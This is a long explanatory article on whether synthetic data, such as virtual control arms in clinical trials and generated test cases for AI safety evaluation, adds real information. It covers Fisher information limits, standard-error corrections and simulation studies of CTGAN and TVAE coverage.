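# Generated test cases and the data behind them: what virtual control arms in clinical trials show about validating AI safety

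## Trials, test sets and the generators fitted to them

In a clinical trial, a virtual control arm is a comparison group whose patients or outcomes come from a statistical model. The nearest equivalent in artificial intelligence is generated test cases, which are inputs produced by a model. Engineers run an AI system on these inputs and count its failures. Both depend on a generator, which is a model fitted to real data to produce artificial records that resemble them. The real data are called the generator's source sample.

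Interest in generators comes from a shortage of real cases. In *Next-generation synthetic trials in hematology with generative artificial intelligence*, Eckardt, Bornhäuser and Middeke (2026) write that bringing a single cancer drug to market costs an estimated billion dollars or more and takes almost a decade, and that recruitment failure is one of the top reasons cancer trials falter. Across medicine, between 20% and 30% of randomised trials miss their enrolment target, according to Fernandes, Porcher and colleagues (2025) in *Evaluating Virtual-Control-Augmented Trials for Reproducing Treatment Effects from Original RCTs*. AI developers often have plenty of inputs, but the failures they most need to measure are rare. Showing statistically that one automated driving system has fewer severe crashes than another takes hundreds of millions of miles, according to *When Compliance Data Masquerades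 as Evaluation* (2026). Producing more records with a fitted generator, by contrast, is "computationally costless", as Fernandes and colleagues put it. It is much less clear what those records add to a claim about a drug or about the safety of a machine.

### The randomised trial

A randomised controlled trial assigns participants by chance to groups, called arms. One arm gets the new treatment, and the control arm gets a placebo, the usual care or an older drug. For a yes-or-no outcome such as death, a common measure of the treatment effect is the share of patients who die in the treated arm minus the share who die in the control arm.

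The control arm is used to estimate how the treated patients would have fared without the treatment, which nobody can observe. Patients differ in age, in how ill they are and in ways that no doctor has recorded. If doctors chose who got the drug, any of these differences might be correlated with their choices, and its effect might be mistaken for the drug's. Assigning patients by coin toss is unrelated to these differences, so before treatment the arms differ only by chance.

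The standard error is how far an estimate typically falls from the truth because it comes from only a sample. If a trial has n₁ treated patients and n₀ controls, and the outcome occurs in shares p₁ and p₀ of them, the standard error of the difference between the two shares is √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀). Halving it takes four times as many patients in both arms.

The International Stroke Trial tested aspirin and heparin in 19,435 patients. In the comparison that Fernandes and colleagues took from it, the share of patients who were dead or dependent on others was 1.2 percentage points lower with treatment, with a standard error of 1.4 points. The 95% confidence interval, a range built by a method that should capture the true value 95 times in 100, therefore runs from about 3.9 points lower to 1.5 points higher. Because this range includes zero, the data do not establish an effect. Claiming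 an effect where none exists is a type 1 error, and trial statisticians usually plan their analysis to keep the risk of this error at 5%.

All of this covers only sampling luck. A trial that enrols only patients from large city hospitals can have a tiny standard error and still mislead a doctor in a rural area. The target population is the group of patients the claim is about, and no formula guarantees that the enrolled patients resemble them.

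### The evaluation of an AI system

Machine-learning developers split their data in two. They use the training data to set the system's parameters and a held-back test set to measure its performance. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, says that "anything goes on the training set", but the test set is for ranking the models. The separation matters because a system can do well on cases from its training without doing well on new ones. It breaks down easily because public test questions get into training data. For that reason, the US standards agency NIST began testing models in July 2026 on datasets that developers cannot access, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

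*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) sets out the procedure formally. Let P be the deployment distribution, meaning every input the system will receive in use, weighted by how often it will occur. The tester draws an input X from P, runs the system and records its output A, which may be a single answer or an agent's whole log of actions. A function fail(A) then returns 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The failure rate is the average of fail over P, so P corresponds to the target population. In practice, developers approximate P with past user requests or the work of beta testers. The value of fail(A) is the verdict, and obtaining it adds to the cost of testing. It can come from a person, a fixed rule or another language model acting as judge. Li and colleagues treat the language model judge as a cheap but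 imperfect proxy.

Suppose a hospital wants a system that reads an emergency patient's record and warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The hospital has 21,000 past records with known diagnoses. It trains the system on 20,000 of them and tests it on the other 1,000. The system gets 30 wrong, so its estimated failure rate is 3%, with a standard error of √(0.03 × 0.97/1,000), or about half a percentage point.

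That half point applies to a claim about future patients, and testers do not always say whether they are making that kind of claim. NIST's *New Report*, from February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider set of similar questions. Safety claims nearly always concern generalized accuracy. Its intervals are wider because the test contains only a selection of those questions, so two language models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

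The number of test cases needed depends on how rare the failure is. If a system produces harmful output on 1% of prompts, the chance that it passes all of 299 independent prompts is 0.99 to the power 299, or just under 5%. Kaur (2026), who works at a security company's research lab, gives 299 in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* as the number of prompts needed to keep the risk of false certification below 5%. For a harm that occurs once in 100,000 prompts, the same calculation gives about 300,000 prompts. Kaur compares this with the power calculations that medicine requires of trials, and adds two conditions that more prompts alone cannot meet. The test inputs must represent the deployment distribution, and passing must be evidence of a general property of the system rather than of skill at the test.

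A known mismatch with the target population can sometimes be corrected. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes a method for systems with a defined range of operating conditions, such as self-driving cars. The method sorts test cases into classes and weights each class by its modelled probability in use. If a car fails in 4% of rainy scenes and 1% of dry ones, and half the test scenes are rainy, the raw failure rate is 2.5%. If it rains during a tenth of real driving, the weighted rate is 1.3%. This correction requires a reliable estimate of how often it rains during real driving, which must come from a source other than the test.

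### Three practices under one name

Medical researchers use "synthetic control arm" for at least three different things, and much confusion follows from it.

In the oldest usage, the controls are real people who were never in the trial and so were not randomly assigned to a treatment group. In draft guidance from February 2023, the FDA, the American drug regulator, called such a group an external control arm and allowed for patients from an earlier time as well as from the same period. The review *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports that erdafitinib, a bladder cancer drug, won accelerated approval with a comparison group taken from electronic health records. External controls can replace a trial's control arm or supplement a randomised one. Shu Yang (2026), a statistician at North Carolina State University, calls a trial that does the latter a hybrid controlled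 trial.

Elsewhere the phrase means the output of a model trained on earlier studies. In *Digital Twins for Clinical Development*, Jingyuan Yang (2026) writes this as Ŷᵢ(0) = f̂(Xᵢ), where Xᵢ is the characteristics that enrolled patient i had at the start, f̂ is a model trained on past control patients, and Ŷᵢ(0) is the patient's predicted outcome under the control treatment. Such a prediction for one enrolled patient is often called a digital twin. In the primer *Role of health digital twins in oncology drug development*, a synthetic control arm consists of one digital twin for every treated patient. Eckardt and colleagues instead trained a generator on 1,606 leukaemia patients from previous trials to produce whole artificial patients, who match the old cohort as a group but correspond to no individual. In both versions, the information about untreated patients comes from outside the current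 trial.

The remaining practice uses no outside information. Investigators recruit part of the planned control arm, fit a generator to those patients and use it to produce the rest. This is a same-sample generator, meaning that its source sample is data the study already has. When Fernandes and colleagues re-ran completed trials with this design, the treatment effects were unreliable. The design is attractive because it lowers the calculated standard error. In a trial with 1,000 treated patients and 500 controls, where about 30% of each arm has a bad outcome, the standard error of the difference is 2.5 percentage points. Adding 500 generated controls and analysing them as though they were recruited patients lowers the calculated figure to 2.0 points, even though the investigators have observed no additional patients.

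Pasculli, Virgolin and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Data in Healthcare and Drug Development*, found inconsistent terminology across 91 uses in the medical literature. Researchers had applied "synthetic control arm" to cancer registries, pooled data from old trials and the output of generative AI. One group had used "virtual control arm" for a bootstrap, which draws new samples, with replacement, from the existing patients. Pasculli and colleagues sensibly propose keeping "synthetic" for data generated by an algorithm and "external" for real patients from elsewhere, but usage has not settled. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Concept Paper on the Development of a Reflection Paper* (2026), even external controls still lack a standard definition, so a reader who sees one of these terms has to look up where the patients came from.

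### How CTGAN and TVAE produce a patient

CTGAN and TVAE, the generators that Fernandes and colleagues fitted to trial data, both come from *Modeling Tabular Data using Conditional GAN* (Xu, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues, 2019). Both make artificial rows for tables that mix numbers with categories, and such tables are hard to imitate. In the paper's eight real datasets, 57 of 123 numerical columns had more than one peak, and in 636 of 1,048 categorical columns a single value filled over 90% of the rows. To handle multiple peaks, both methods recode each number as the peak it belongs to plus its distance from the centre of that peak. CTGAN is a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks trained against each other. One turns random numbers into a row, and the other, the critic, scores rows to separate generated ones from real ones. Training adjusts the critic to widen the gap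 in scores and the row-making network to close it. To avoid losing rare categories, each training step picks a column and then a value in it, choosing rare values more often than they occur in the table, and requires a row with that value. TVAE is a variational autoencoder. Its encoder compresses a row into a small region of a 128-dimensional space, and its decoder rebuilds the row from a point in that region. Training favours accurate rebuilding while keeping the regions close to a standard bell-shaped distribution. To make a new patient, the user draws a random point from that distribution and decodes it.

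CTGAN and TVAE are no longer new. *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026) classes them as traditional methods, and *A Closer Look on Memorization in Tabular Diffusion Model* (2025) includes them alongside TabDDPM, a diffusion generator, which learns to remove noise step by step. They remain common baselines and are simple enough to show what information goes into a generator. Apart from the design of the networks, everything CTGAN or TVAE contains about patients comes from the rows of one table.

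Developers usually grade a generator by its fidelity, or how closely its output matches the source sample. Fernandes and colleagues scored fidelity by averaging two comparisons, one of each column's distribution and one of the relations between pairs of columns. But they observe that a trial needs generated patients who resemble people outside the training table. A generator can have high fidelity to a sample of 500 patients who happen to be unusually healthy and still produce patients who are healthier than those outside the sample.

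### Four sources for generated test cases

Where the data comes from matters just as much when it is used to test an AI system. The hospital with the sepsis detector could get its extra test cases from four places.

It could fit CTGAN to the 20,000 training records and use it to generate a million more. This is close to normal practice in research on generators. Xu and colleagues split each table, fitted the generator to the training part and kept the rest as real data. The detector would then be tested on artificial patients modelled on the ones it was trained on.

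Or it could fit the generator to the 1,000 test records and produce 100,000 cases. If the detector again failed on 3%, the standard error under the usual formula would fall from 0.5 to about 0.05 percentage points. As with the half-recruited control arm, this generator is a same-sample one. A generator fitted to the training records is also same-sample, since the detector already uses those records.

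Suppose instead that three other hospitals share 50,000 records that were not used to build or test the detector, and the generator is fitted to them. Its output then carries information that the first hospital did not have, perhaps about older patients or different laboratory equipment. That information may not apply to the first hospital's future patients. A language model that writes test prompts can also add information if its training text came from elsewhere, although that text may overlap with the training data of the system under test.

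Finally, the hospital could build a simulator instead of relying mainly on patient records. Physiologists would write equations for how temperature, heart rate and blood pressure change as an infection spreads, and the program would use them to produce the course of an illness from any starting condition. Pasculli and colleagues call such data process-driven, in contrast to the data-driven output of a fitted generator, and note that drug regulators have accepted process-driven models for decades. Engineers already test machines this way. Jingyuan Yang mentions fleets of autonomous forklifts that are trained and tested in a virtual warehouse before they enter a real one. A simulator is based on knowledge rather than a sample, although its builders generally set some of the constants from measurements, which come from a particular population.

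## What theory says about the information in generated samples

If the hospital fits a generator to its 1,000 test records and produces 100,000 more, the usual standard error formula counts each generated record as a new patient. Fisher information, which measures how much a dataset can reveal about an unknown quantity, shows how wrong that count is.

### Fisher information and the limit on generated data

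Suppose a tester wants to estimate an AI system's unknown failure rate, θ. For each possible value of θ, the tester can calculate the likelihood, which is the probability of getting the observed test results if that value were correct. The more steeply the likelihood drops on either side of its peak, the narrower the range of failure rates that fit the data well. Fisher information is the average sharpness of that peak, measured as minus the expected second derivative of the logarithm of the likelihood with respect to θ.

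Fisher information adds up across independent tests. One pass-or-fail test of a system with failure rate p carries 1/(p(1 − p)) units, so n tests carry n/(p(1 − p)). The reciprocal, p(1 − p)/n, is the square of the standard error. More generally, by the Cramér–Rao theorem, the variance of an unbiased estimate (one that is right on average over repeated samples) cannot be smaller than the reciprocal of the Fisher information.

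In *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge*, Dale, Rodu and Baiocchi (2026) work out what generated data add to this total. X is the real data and S is the generated data. The generator can be any rule that turns a sample into a probability distribution and then draws from it, which includes CTGAN and much simpler methods. The only requirement is that S depends on X and on nothing else that reflects θ.

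The proof takes a few lines. The probability of obtaining both X and S is a product:

p(X; θ) × q(S | X)

The first factor depends on θ because the true failure rate affects which real data turn up. The second factor doesn't depend on θ because, once the real records are fixed, the generator draws from them in the same way whatever the true failure rate is. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, log p(X; θ) + log q(S | X). The second term is constant in θ, so its derivative is zero. The peak is therefore equally sharp with or without S, and I(X, S) = I(X).

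The generated data S alone cannot hold more information about θ than the source sample X. The information in the pair is the information in S plus whatever X adds once S is known, or I(X, S) = I(S) + I(X | S). Neither part can be negative, so I(S) ≤ I(X). S can also hold far less than X. Dale and colleagues mention the extreme case of a generator that ignores its input and always draws from the same bell curve, so its output contains no information about θ.

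The bootstrap is a familiar example. Each draw picks one of the n real records with probability 1/n, so k draws add −k log n to the log-likelihood, and this term doesn't depend on θ. Statisticians use the bootstrap to gauge how much an estimate would vary between samples of size n, but even a million draws add no information about θ to a small trial. The same is true of samples from a neural network fitted to the same records, however realistic they look.

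Bayesian statistics leads to the same conclusion. The posterior distribution describes what an analyst should believe after seeing X. It already includes everything X implies, so data drawn from it give no reason to change it. Dale and colleagues warn against giving generated records the same weight as real ones. For an analyst who does this, the easiest way to reach any desired precision is to keep generating records, and the analyst's conclusions drift towards whatever the generator contains.

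*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) derives a similar limit for training models on generated data. It calls a process "information-closed" if it receives no information about the underlying source beyond the original observations. A process is no longer closed when it receives outside signals, such as those from an independent verifier or a real environment. Running a real AI system on a generated input provides such a signal, whereas a virtual patient's outcome comes from the generator itself.

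### Three failures in 300 tests

Suppose a team runs a system on 300 real inputs and sees three failures. The estimated failure rate is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2% to 2.9%. The team then fits a generator to the 300 records, each containing an input and its result. The generator reproduces the 1% failure rate, so about 1,000 of the 100,000 new records it produces are failures. The usual formula now gives an interval from about 0.94% to 1.06%, which is more than twenty times narrower, although nobody has run the system again.

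The wide interval allows for the possibility that the 300 inputs were unrepresentative by chance. If the true failure rate were 2%, a test of that size would still show three or fewer failures about 15% of the time, yet the narrow interval excludes 2%.

Even a true rate of exactly 1% usually falls outside the interval this procedure produces. The interval contains 1% only if the real test yields exactly three failures, because two would centre it near 0.67% and four near 1.33%. When the randomness of the generated records is also included, the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate about 21% of the time.

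The problem is worse if the real test shows no failures, which is likely when a team is looking for rare ones. 300 passes are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1%, by the calculation behind Kaur's figure of 299 prompts. A bootstrap of those 300 records can never produce a failure, because there is none to copy. A neural network might occasionally produce one by blending records, but how often would depend on its design and training settings, since the sample contains no failures to learn from. If the network generates 100,000 passes and the team applies the same calculation to them, the upper limit drops from about 1% to 0.003%.

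### The corrected standard error

Survey statisticians met this problem when they made artificial data to protect privacy. Raab, Nowok and Dibben (2014), in *Practical data synthesis for large samples*, wanted to give researchers artificial extracts from the UK Longitudinal Studies, which link census answers to births, deaths and other records, because confidentiality rules keep most researchers from using the real files. Anyone who draws conclusions about the population from an extract needs a standard error that reflects the real people whose records it is based on.

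Decruyenaere, Dehaene and colleagues (2023), in *The Real Deal Behind the Artificial Appeal*, derive the correction by following the two stages at which chance enters. Chance first decides which n real records end up in the sample. The generator fitted to them has its own value for the quantity of interest, such as a 1% failure rate, and from one real sample to another this value varies around the truth with variance σ²/n. For a failure rate, σ² is p(1 − p). Chance enters again when the generator emits m records, and the estimate from those records varies around the generator's value with variance σ²/m. The law of total variance adds the two:

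true variance = σ²/n + σ²/m

The naive formula includes only σ²/m. Dividing the true variance by the naive one and taking the square root gives the correction:

corrected standard error = naive standard error × √(1 + m/n)

With 300 real records and 100,000 generated ones, the multiplier is about 18.3. It raises the naive standard error from 0.031 percentage points to 0.575, compared with 0.574 for the 300 real records alone. Generating more records brings the corrected standard error closer to that of the real data but never below it. When the generated sample is the same size as the real one, the multiplier is 1.41. An analyst who omits the multiplier in that case and runs a test with a nominal type 1 error of 5% will find false effects about 17% of the time.

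This formula applies when generated records are analyzed alone. Investigators with a half-recruited control arm would pool real and generated patients, but the same reasoning applies. In the earlier trial example, adding 500 generated controls to 500 real ones lowered the calculated standard error from 2.5 to 2.0 percentage points. If the generator faithfully reproduces the real controls' outcome rate, the pooled control estimate keeps all the sampling error of the 500 real patients and adds some noise from the generated ones, so the true standard error rises to about 2.7 points. Using many more generated controls would average out the added noise and bring the true standard error back to 2.5 points.

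Both calculations depend on strong assumptions. Raab and colleagues assume that the generating model is the one that produced the real data, which they call "highly unlikely to be exactly true". Decruyenaere and colleagues add that the generator's error must shrink in proportion to 1/√n as the real sample grows. Simple statistical models with a fixed number of parameters generally meet this condition. Networks such as CTGAN and TVAE may not, because their training smooths the data to avoid memorising them, and the resulting distortion can shrink more slowly. Decruyenaere and colleagues therefore describe the correction as "minimal", and in their simulations it was far from sufficient for these networks.

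### The part of the error that more generation cannot remove

A more general account has to allow for a generator that is wrong in its own right. Huang, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models*, split the average squared error of an estimate made from generated data into three terms:

average squared error = sampling variance + training variance + bias²

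The sampling variance comes from drawing a finite number of generated records, and it shrinks towards zero as that number grows. The training variance arises because a different real sample or training run would have produced a different generator. The bias is the generator's average departure from the truth. Generating more records does not reduce the training variance or the bias, so the error cannot fall below the level they jointly set.

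Huang and colleagues observed such a floor in a chemistry problem. They studied how an energy difference in a dissolved molecule fluctuates over time, which normally takes long, compute-intensive simulations. They trained a diffusion model on a single 0.1-nanosecond simulation, used it to generate more data, and compared the results with a 10-nanosecond reference. The error stopped falling at about 4 nanoseconds of generated data, while the error from real simulation kept falling.

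The floor was still lower than the error of the training data. Estimates from the generated data were as accurate as those from 0.25 to 0.50 nanoseconds of real simulation, which is 2.5 to 5 times the amount used for training. That range comes from four models trained on the same stretch of simulation, so it doesn't show how much the result would vary with a different stretch. The type of generator also mattered a great deal. A variational autoencoder trained on the same data reproduced the spread of values but not how they changed over time.

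This gain seems to conflict with the theorem, since the diffusion model's only data was the 0.1 nanoseconds. Huang and colleagues explain it by noting that the Cramér–Rao limit applies only to unbiased estimates. If the generator is a bootstrap, the lowest possible error is exactly that of the real data. A fitted network can have a lower error because it smooths the data, which adds some error from bias but can remove more error from variance.

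### How a generator can improve on its own sample

Particle physicists have made the strongest case for such gains, which they call amplification. Their collision simulations are slow, so they want to train a fast generator on a small batch and use it to produce the rest. Butter, Diefenbacher and colleagues showed in *GANplifying Event Samples* (2020), using simple examples, that a network's output could describe the true distribution better than its training sample. *An information theoretic limit to data amplification* (2024) cites a detector study in which the output of a network trained on 1,000 simulated particle showers was as accurate, on some measures, as a set of up to 50,000 simulated showers.

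*Forecasting Generative Amplification* (Bahl, Diefenbacher and colleagues, 2025) includes a calculation showing that the gain comes from what is already known about the distribution. Suppose 1,000 measurements follow a bell curve whose shape and width are known but whose centre is not. The true centre is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. A physicist wants to know what share of all measurements falls between 0 and 0.5. Counting the measurements in that interval gives an estimate with variance 0.154/n, where n is the number of measurements. The physicist can instead estimate the centre from all 1,000 measurements, draw the bell curve around it and read off the share. The variance is then only about 0.002/n, so for this one question, fitting the curve to 1,000 measurements is as precise as counting with about 70,000.

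The physicist has the full 70-fold gain once the curve is fitted, without generating any measurements. Drawing a billion points from the curve would just be a slow way to calculate the area under it. The gain comes from knowing the curve's shape and width before looking at the data. Fisher information depends on which distributions the analyst considers possible, and ruling out every shape but one makes each measurement more informative. The theorem still holds, because generated data add nothing to what the real data and the assumed shape and width already provide.

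Diefenbacher, Palacios Schweitzer and Kasieczka (2026) make the same point in *Generative Models and Statistical Validation* with ten data points drawn from a parabola. Fitting a parabola to the points locates its minimum much better than taking the lowest point. But they expect no further improvement from fitting the parabola to the output of a generator trained on those ten points, so the generator would not help an analyst who already uses the right structure.

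Dale and colleagues therefore treat generated data as a way to put prior knowledge into an analysis. If turning a picture on its side doesn't change what objects are in it, adding rotated copies to the training data teaches an image classifier this. Researchers have used the equations of magnetic resonance to make artificial scans for the same purpose. This is useful when the model is a black box and the knowledge can't easily be built into it directly. The knowledge still needs a justification from outside the sample, and producing more copies doesn't strengthen that justification.

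An ordinary neural network assumes much less about the data than a model that knows the distribution is a bell curve. According to Diefenbacher and colleagues, it assumes something like a smooth distribution, so the gains are smaller. Bahl and colleagues trained a network on points scattered around a ring. In two dimensions, they estimated that its output was as informative as a real sample about 7 times the size of the training set. In four dimensions, they estimated a factor of 2.8, but a comparison with the known truth gave only 1.3. The estimates relied on the network's measure of its own uncertainty, which understated the uncertainty in four dimensions.

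Assuming smoothness can also be dangerous in safety testing. Suppose the 300 tests are of a self-driving car, with 30 at each of ten levels of rain. If the failure rate is 1% throughout, estimating the rate at one level from its own 30 tests gives a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. A generator that treats all levels alike effectively uses all 300 tests for each, which cuts the standard error to about 0.6. But if the car fails 10% of the time in the heaviest rain and never otherwise, the overall rate is still 1%, and the generator puts the rate in the heaviest rain near 1% as well. That estimate is about nine percentage points too low, and generating more cases won't correct it.

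Diefenbacher and colleagues say that amplification requires the smoothness assumption to hold and the training data to have missed no important feature of the true distribution. They consider this reasonable for physics simulations, where researchers understand and control the process that produces the data, but not for real-world measurements, which probably contain unknown features. They write that "one cannot simply amplify experimental measurement data". Records of how people use an AI system are closer to such measurements than to a controlled simulation, and the failures that most worry safety testers are often narrow features that a small sample can miss.

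### Relevance to the target population, and the data needed to check it

A team that wants more than smoothing has to bring in information from elsewhere. In *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?*, Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026) argue that a generator can help only if its source holds relevant information about the target population. A generator trained only on the team's own sample copies the gaps in that sample, but an external source can fill them. They describe research in which a generator for medical images learned from outside collections, including unlabelled images from the places where a diagnostic system would be used. In experiments, adding the generated images made the system more consistent across groups of patients and better at new sites.

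The theorem also applies to external sources. If three other hospitals fit a generator to their 50,000 records and share only its output, a million generated patients carry at most the information in those 50,000 records. Dale and colleagues point out that the recipient has to know how many real patients the generator was fitted to and whether any of them are already in its own data. Otherwise, patients treated at two of the hospitals might count twice, which would make the standard error too small.

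Checking whether the outside information is relevant to the target population takes real data from that population. Kulynych and colleagues call this a circular dependency, because a shortage of such data is often the reason for using a generator. When the goal is to train a better model, developers can often get around this problem, because a few hundred real cases may be too few for training but enough to test whether the generated data improved the model.

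Estimating an unknown quantity is harder, because the result cannot be checked against a known answer. Investigators whose trial recruited too few patients cannot check whether generated controls moved the estimate closer to the true treatment effect, since that effect is what they set out to learn. Kulynych and colleagues say that such results remain in "epistemic limbo" unless a specialised statistical method provides a guarantee. They leave simulated tests of AI models out of their analysis, but a model's failure rate in future use is also an unknown quantity of this kind.

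A small real sample can still reveal a large error. Suppose a team estimates a failure rate of 1% from generated cases, but the true rate is 5%. In 300 new real tests, about 15 would fail, instead of the three expected at 1%. If the true rate were 1.5%, four or five would fail, too few to distinguish that rate from 1%. Confirming an interval as narrow as 0.94% to 1.06% would take about 100,000 real tests, enough to estimate the rate without the generated cases.

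## Simulation studies where the true answer is known

A trial produces one sample and one confidence interval, and nobody can check whether that interval contains the true effect. Coverage and the type 1 error rate describe how a method performs over many samples, so measuring them requires many samples and a known true value, both of which simulation provides. The researcher specifies an artificial population, including the true value of the quantity of interest, and a computer draws a sample from it to stand in for the real data. The researcher then fits a generator to that sample, produces new records, analyses them in the usual way and notes whether the 95% interval contains the true value. Over a few hundred repetitions, the share of intervals that contain the true value is an estimate of coverage. With 200 repetitions and a true coverage of 95%, that estimate has a standard error of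 about 1.5 percentage points, which is precise enough to reveal a serious failure.

### Five clinical variables and 200 repetitions

Decruyenaere and colleagues applied this design to generated patient records. Their simulated population had five variables: age, disease stage, a biomarker with a skewed distribution, whether the patient received a therapy, and whether the patient died. They drew 200 samples at each of five sizes, from 50 to 5,000 patients, and for each sample generated as many artificial patients as it contained.

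They compared CTGAN and TVAE with statistical generators. One of these, Synthpop, generates each patient's data one variable at a time, predicting each from the earlier ones with an ordinary regression model. Another, a Bayesian network, stores the probability of each value of a variable given the variables it depends on.

With real data, the standard error shrinks in proportion to n^(−0.5), where n is the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many patients. With an exponent of 0.4 it takes almost six times as many, and with 0.19 about 38 times as many. The table lists the exponents that Decruyenaere and colleagues estimated, and how far the usual formula understated the actual error in CTGAN's data.

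| Quantity estimated | Exponent, real data | Exponent, Synthpop | Exponent, CTGAN | CTGAN error understated, n = 50 | CTGAN error understated, n = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean age | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 46% | 79% |
| Mean biomarker | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 36% | 76% |
| Share on therapy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.19 | overstated by 131% | 57% |
| Share who died | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 10% | 47% |
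| Effect of age on death | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 9% | 1% |
| Effect of therapy on death | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.51 | overstated by 18% | 14% |

For mean age, the actual error was 1.9 times the reported one with 50 patients and 4.7 times with 5,000. When Decruyenaere and colleagues used the usual formula to test whether mean age equalled the value they had set, they wrongly rejected this true hypothesis more than 5% of the time. The Raab correction brought the rate down to about 5% for the statistical generators, with some loss of power (the chance of detecting a real difference), but not for CTGAN or TVAE.

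CTGAN did worst on the last two rows, even though they look reassuring. Its standard errors were roughly right, but its estimates were close to zero. The estimated effect of age on death was 96% too small with 50 patients and 98% too small with 5,000, so CTGAN had essentially lost the relationship. Decruyenaere and colleagues suspect that their own tuning was to blame. They chose CTGAN's settings using a similarity score that compares one column at a time, and a generator can do well on such a score without preserving any relation between columns.

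The comparison somewhat favored synthpop and one of the Bayesian networks, which received a correct diagram of which variables depend on which, while CTGAN and TVAE had to learn these dependencies from the data. Even with the diagram, that Bayesian network lost more than half of the effect of age on death because it sorted ages into coarse bands.

Decruyenaere and colleagues then repeated the test with real records, treating 45,222 people from a US census dataset as the whole population. They drew samples of 5,000, fitted CTGAN to each with its default settings, and generated 5,000 synthetic records each time. Intervals from the real samples contained the population's mean age 95.5% of the time, compared with 12% for intervals from CTGAN's data, or 13% after correction. With Synthpop, coverage was 83.5% before correction and 95% after, but for the effect of age on income, the correction raised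 Synthpop's coverage only from 70.5% to 87%.

CTGAN's estimates of mean age were on average only 1.6% too low. But each newly trained generator was off by a different amount, and the estimates varied about 16 times as widely as the usual formula implied. Averaging over 200 generators cancels most of this variation. An investigator with a single generator can't do that, and the correction, which widens the interval by a factor of 1.41 here, does little to make up for a 16-fold difference.

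### Why coverage falls as the data grow

Going from 50 rows to 5,000 makes the usual standard error ten times smaller, whatever produced the rows. A neural generator's actual error shrinks more slowly, because its training optimizes overall fit rather than the accuracy of any particular quantity, such as mean age. The reported error therefore understates the actual error by a larger factor as the sample grows. The correction stays at a factor of 1.41 however large the two samples are, so it cannot make up for the growing difference.

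Coverage falls even faster if only the generated sample grows. Hou and Wang (2026), in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*, work out exactly an example in which 45% of people would answer yes to a survey question, but a language model standing in for them answers yes 50% of the time. With 100 generated answers, the 95% interval contains the true 45% in 81.4% of cases. With 1,000 answers, it does so in only 10.9% of cases, because the interval has narrowed around the wrong value.

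A generator can also turn a chance difference into an apparent finding. Suppose two groups of patients differ by one standard error, purely by chance. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if there is no real one, is then about 0.32, and no researcher would report an effect. If a faithful generator adds ten records for every real one, the dataset becomes eleven times larger, the calculated standard error becomes 3.3 times smaller, and the p-value for the same difference falls to about 0.001.

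Lötsch, Himmelspach and Kringel (2025), in *Dimensionality-modulated generative AI for safe biomedical dataset augmentation*, showed this with 1,000 points arranged in two interlocking rings. In the original data, the rings differed significantly on only one of three coordinates. As the researchers added 1, 10, 50 and then 100 generated points per real point, the differences between the rings became steadily more significant. This happened with genGMM, which models the data as a mixture of bell curves, and to a lesser degree with their own genESOM, which uses a neural map of the data. Interlocking rings of equal size can't share a centre, so they must differ somewhere, and the example therefore isn't a clean test of false findings.

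The other dataset gives a cleaner test because both groups came from identical distributions, so any variable selected as informative is a false positive. A standard variable selection procedure produced no false positives with one generated record per real record, and two with five generated records per real record.

Lötsch and colleagues turned this into a warning system. After genESOM has learned the structure of the data, they add a shuffled copy of every variable, which can't carry real information, and stop generating once the shuffled copies start to look informative. They conclude that doubling a dataset is often safe. That may hold for ranking variables, but it doesn't hold for ordinary significance tests. If a faithful generator doubles a sample and the analyst treats every record as real, a test with a nominal 5% error rate finds false effects more than 20% of the time.

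### Attempts to restore coverage

One remedy is to generate several datasets and combine the results. El Emam, Mosquera and colleagues (2024), in *An evaluation of the replicability of analyses using synthetic health data*, tested this on populations built from a colon cancer trial's control arm, a Canadian health survey and a Danish cancer register. They drew 1,000 samples from each population, generated up to 20 datasets per sample and averaged the regression estimates, using a formula that adds the uncertainty from generating the data to the variance. Confidence intervals from a single dataset analysed without the formula were misleading. With at least ten datasets combined, intervals from a generator based on decision trees reached the nominal 95% coverage, while those from CTGAN did considerably worse. Making the generated datasets larger than the original helped only marginally. With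 ten datasets of the original size, the combined standard error is about 5% larger than that of the real sample.

*Debiasing Synthetic Data Generated by Deep Generative Models* (Decruyenaere, Dehaene and colleagues, 2024), from the Ghent group behind the original simulations, proposes a different repair for neural generators. It leaves the generator as it is and adjusts the output. Suppose the average age is 60 in the real sample but 63 across a million records from the generator. The data holder subtracts three years from every generated patient's age. A similar but more elaborate shift corrects a regression coefficient. The analyst then applies the Raab correction, which now works better because the slow-shrinking part of the error is mostly gone.

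In 250 repetitions with four clinical variables, CTGAN with default settings had an exponent of 0.01 for mean age, so a hundredfold increase in patients barely reduced the error. Debiasing raised the exponent to 0.50 for CTGAN and from 0.21 to 0.47 for TVAE. It also returned coverage for mean age to about 95% with both generators. For the effect of a therapy on blood pressure, coverage reached 95% with TVAE but stayed lower with CTGAN. Decruyenaere and colleagues think this is probably because they trained the generator and calculated the shift on the same patients.

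They also treated 19,285 patients from the International Stroke Trial as a population and drew samples of 500 from it. In the 15 repetitions they plot, seven of the intervals from unadjusted generated data missed the true effect of aspirin on deaths, while all 15 debiased intervals contained it. But the generator settings from their earlier simulation gave biased estimates on the stroke data, so they highlighted results with different settings. An investigator running a new trial wouldn't know the true effect and might not notice that the settings were poor.

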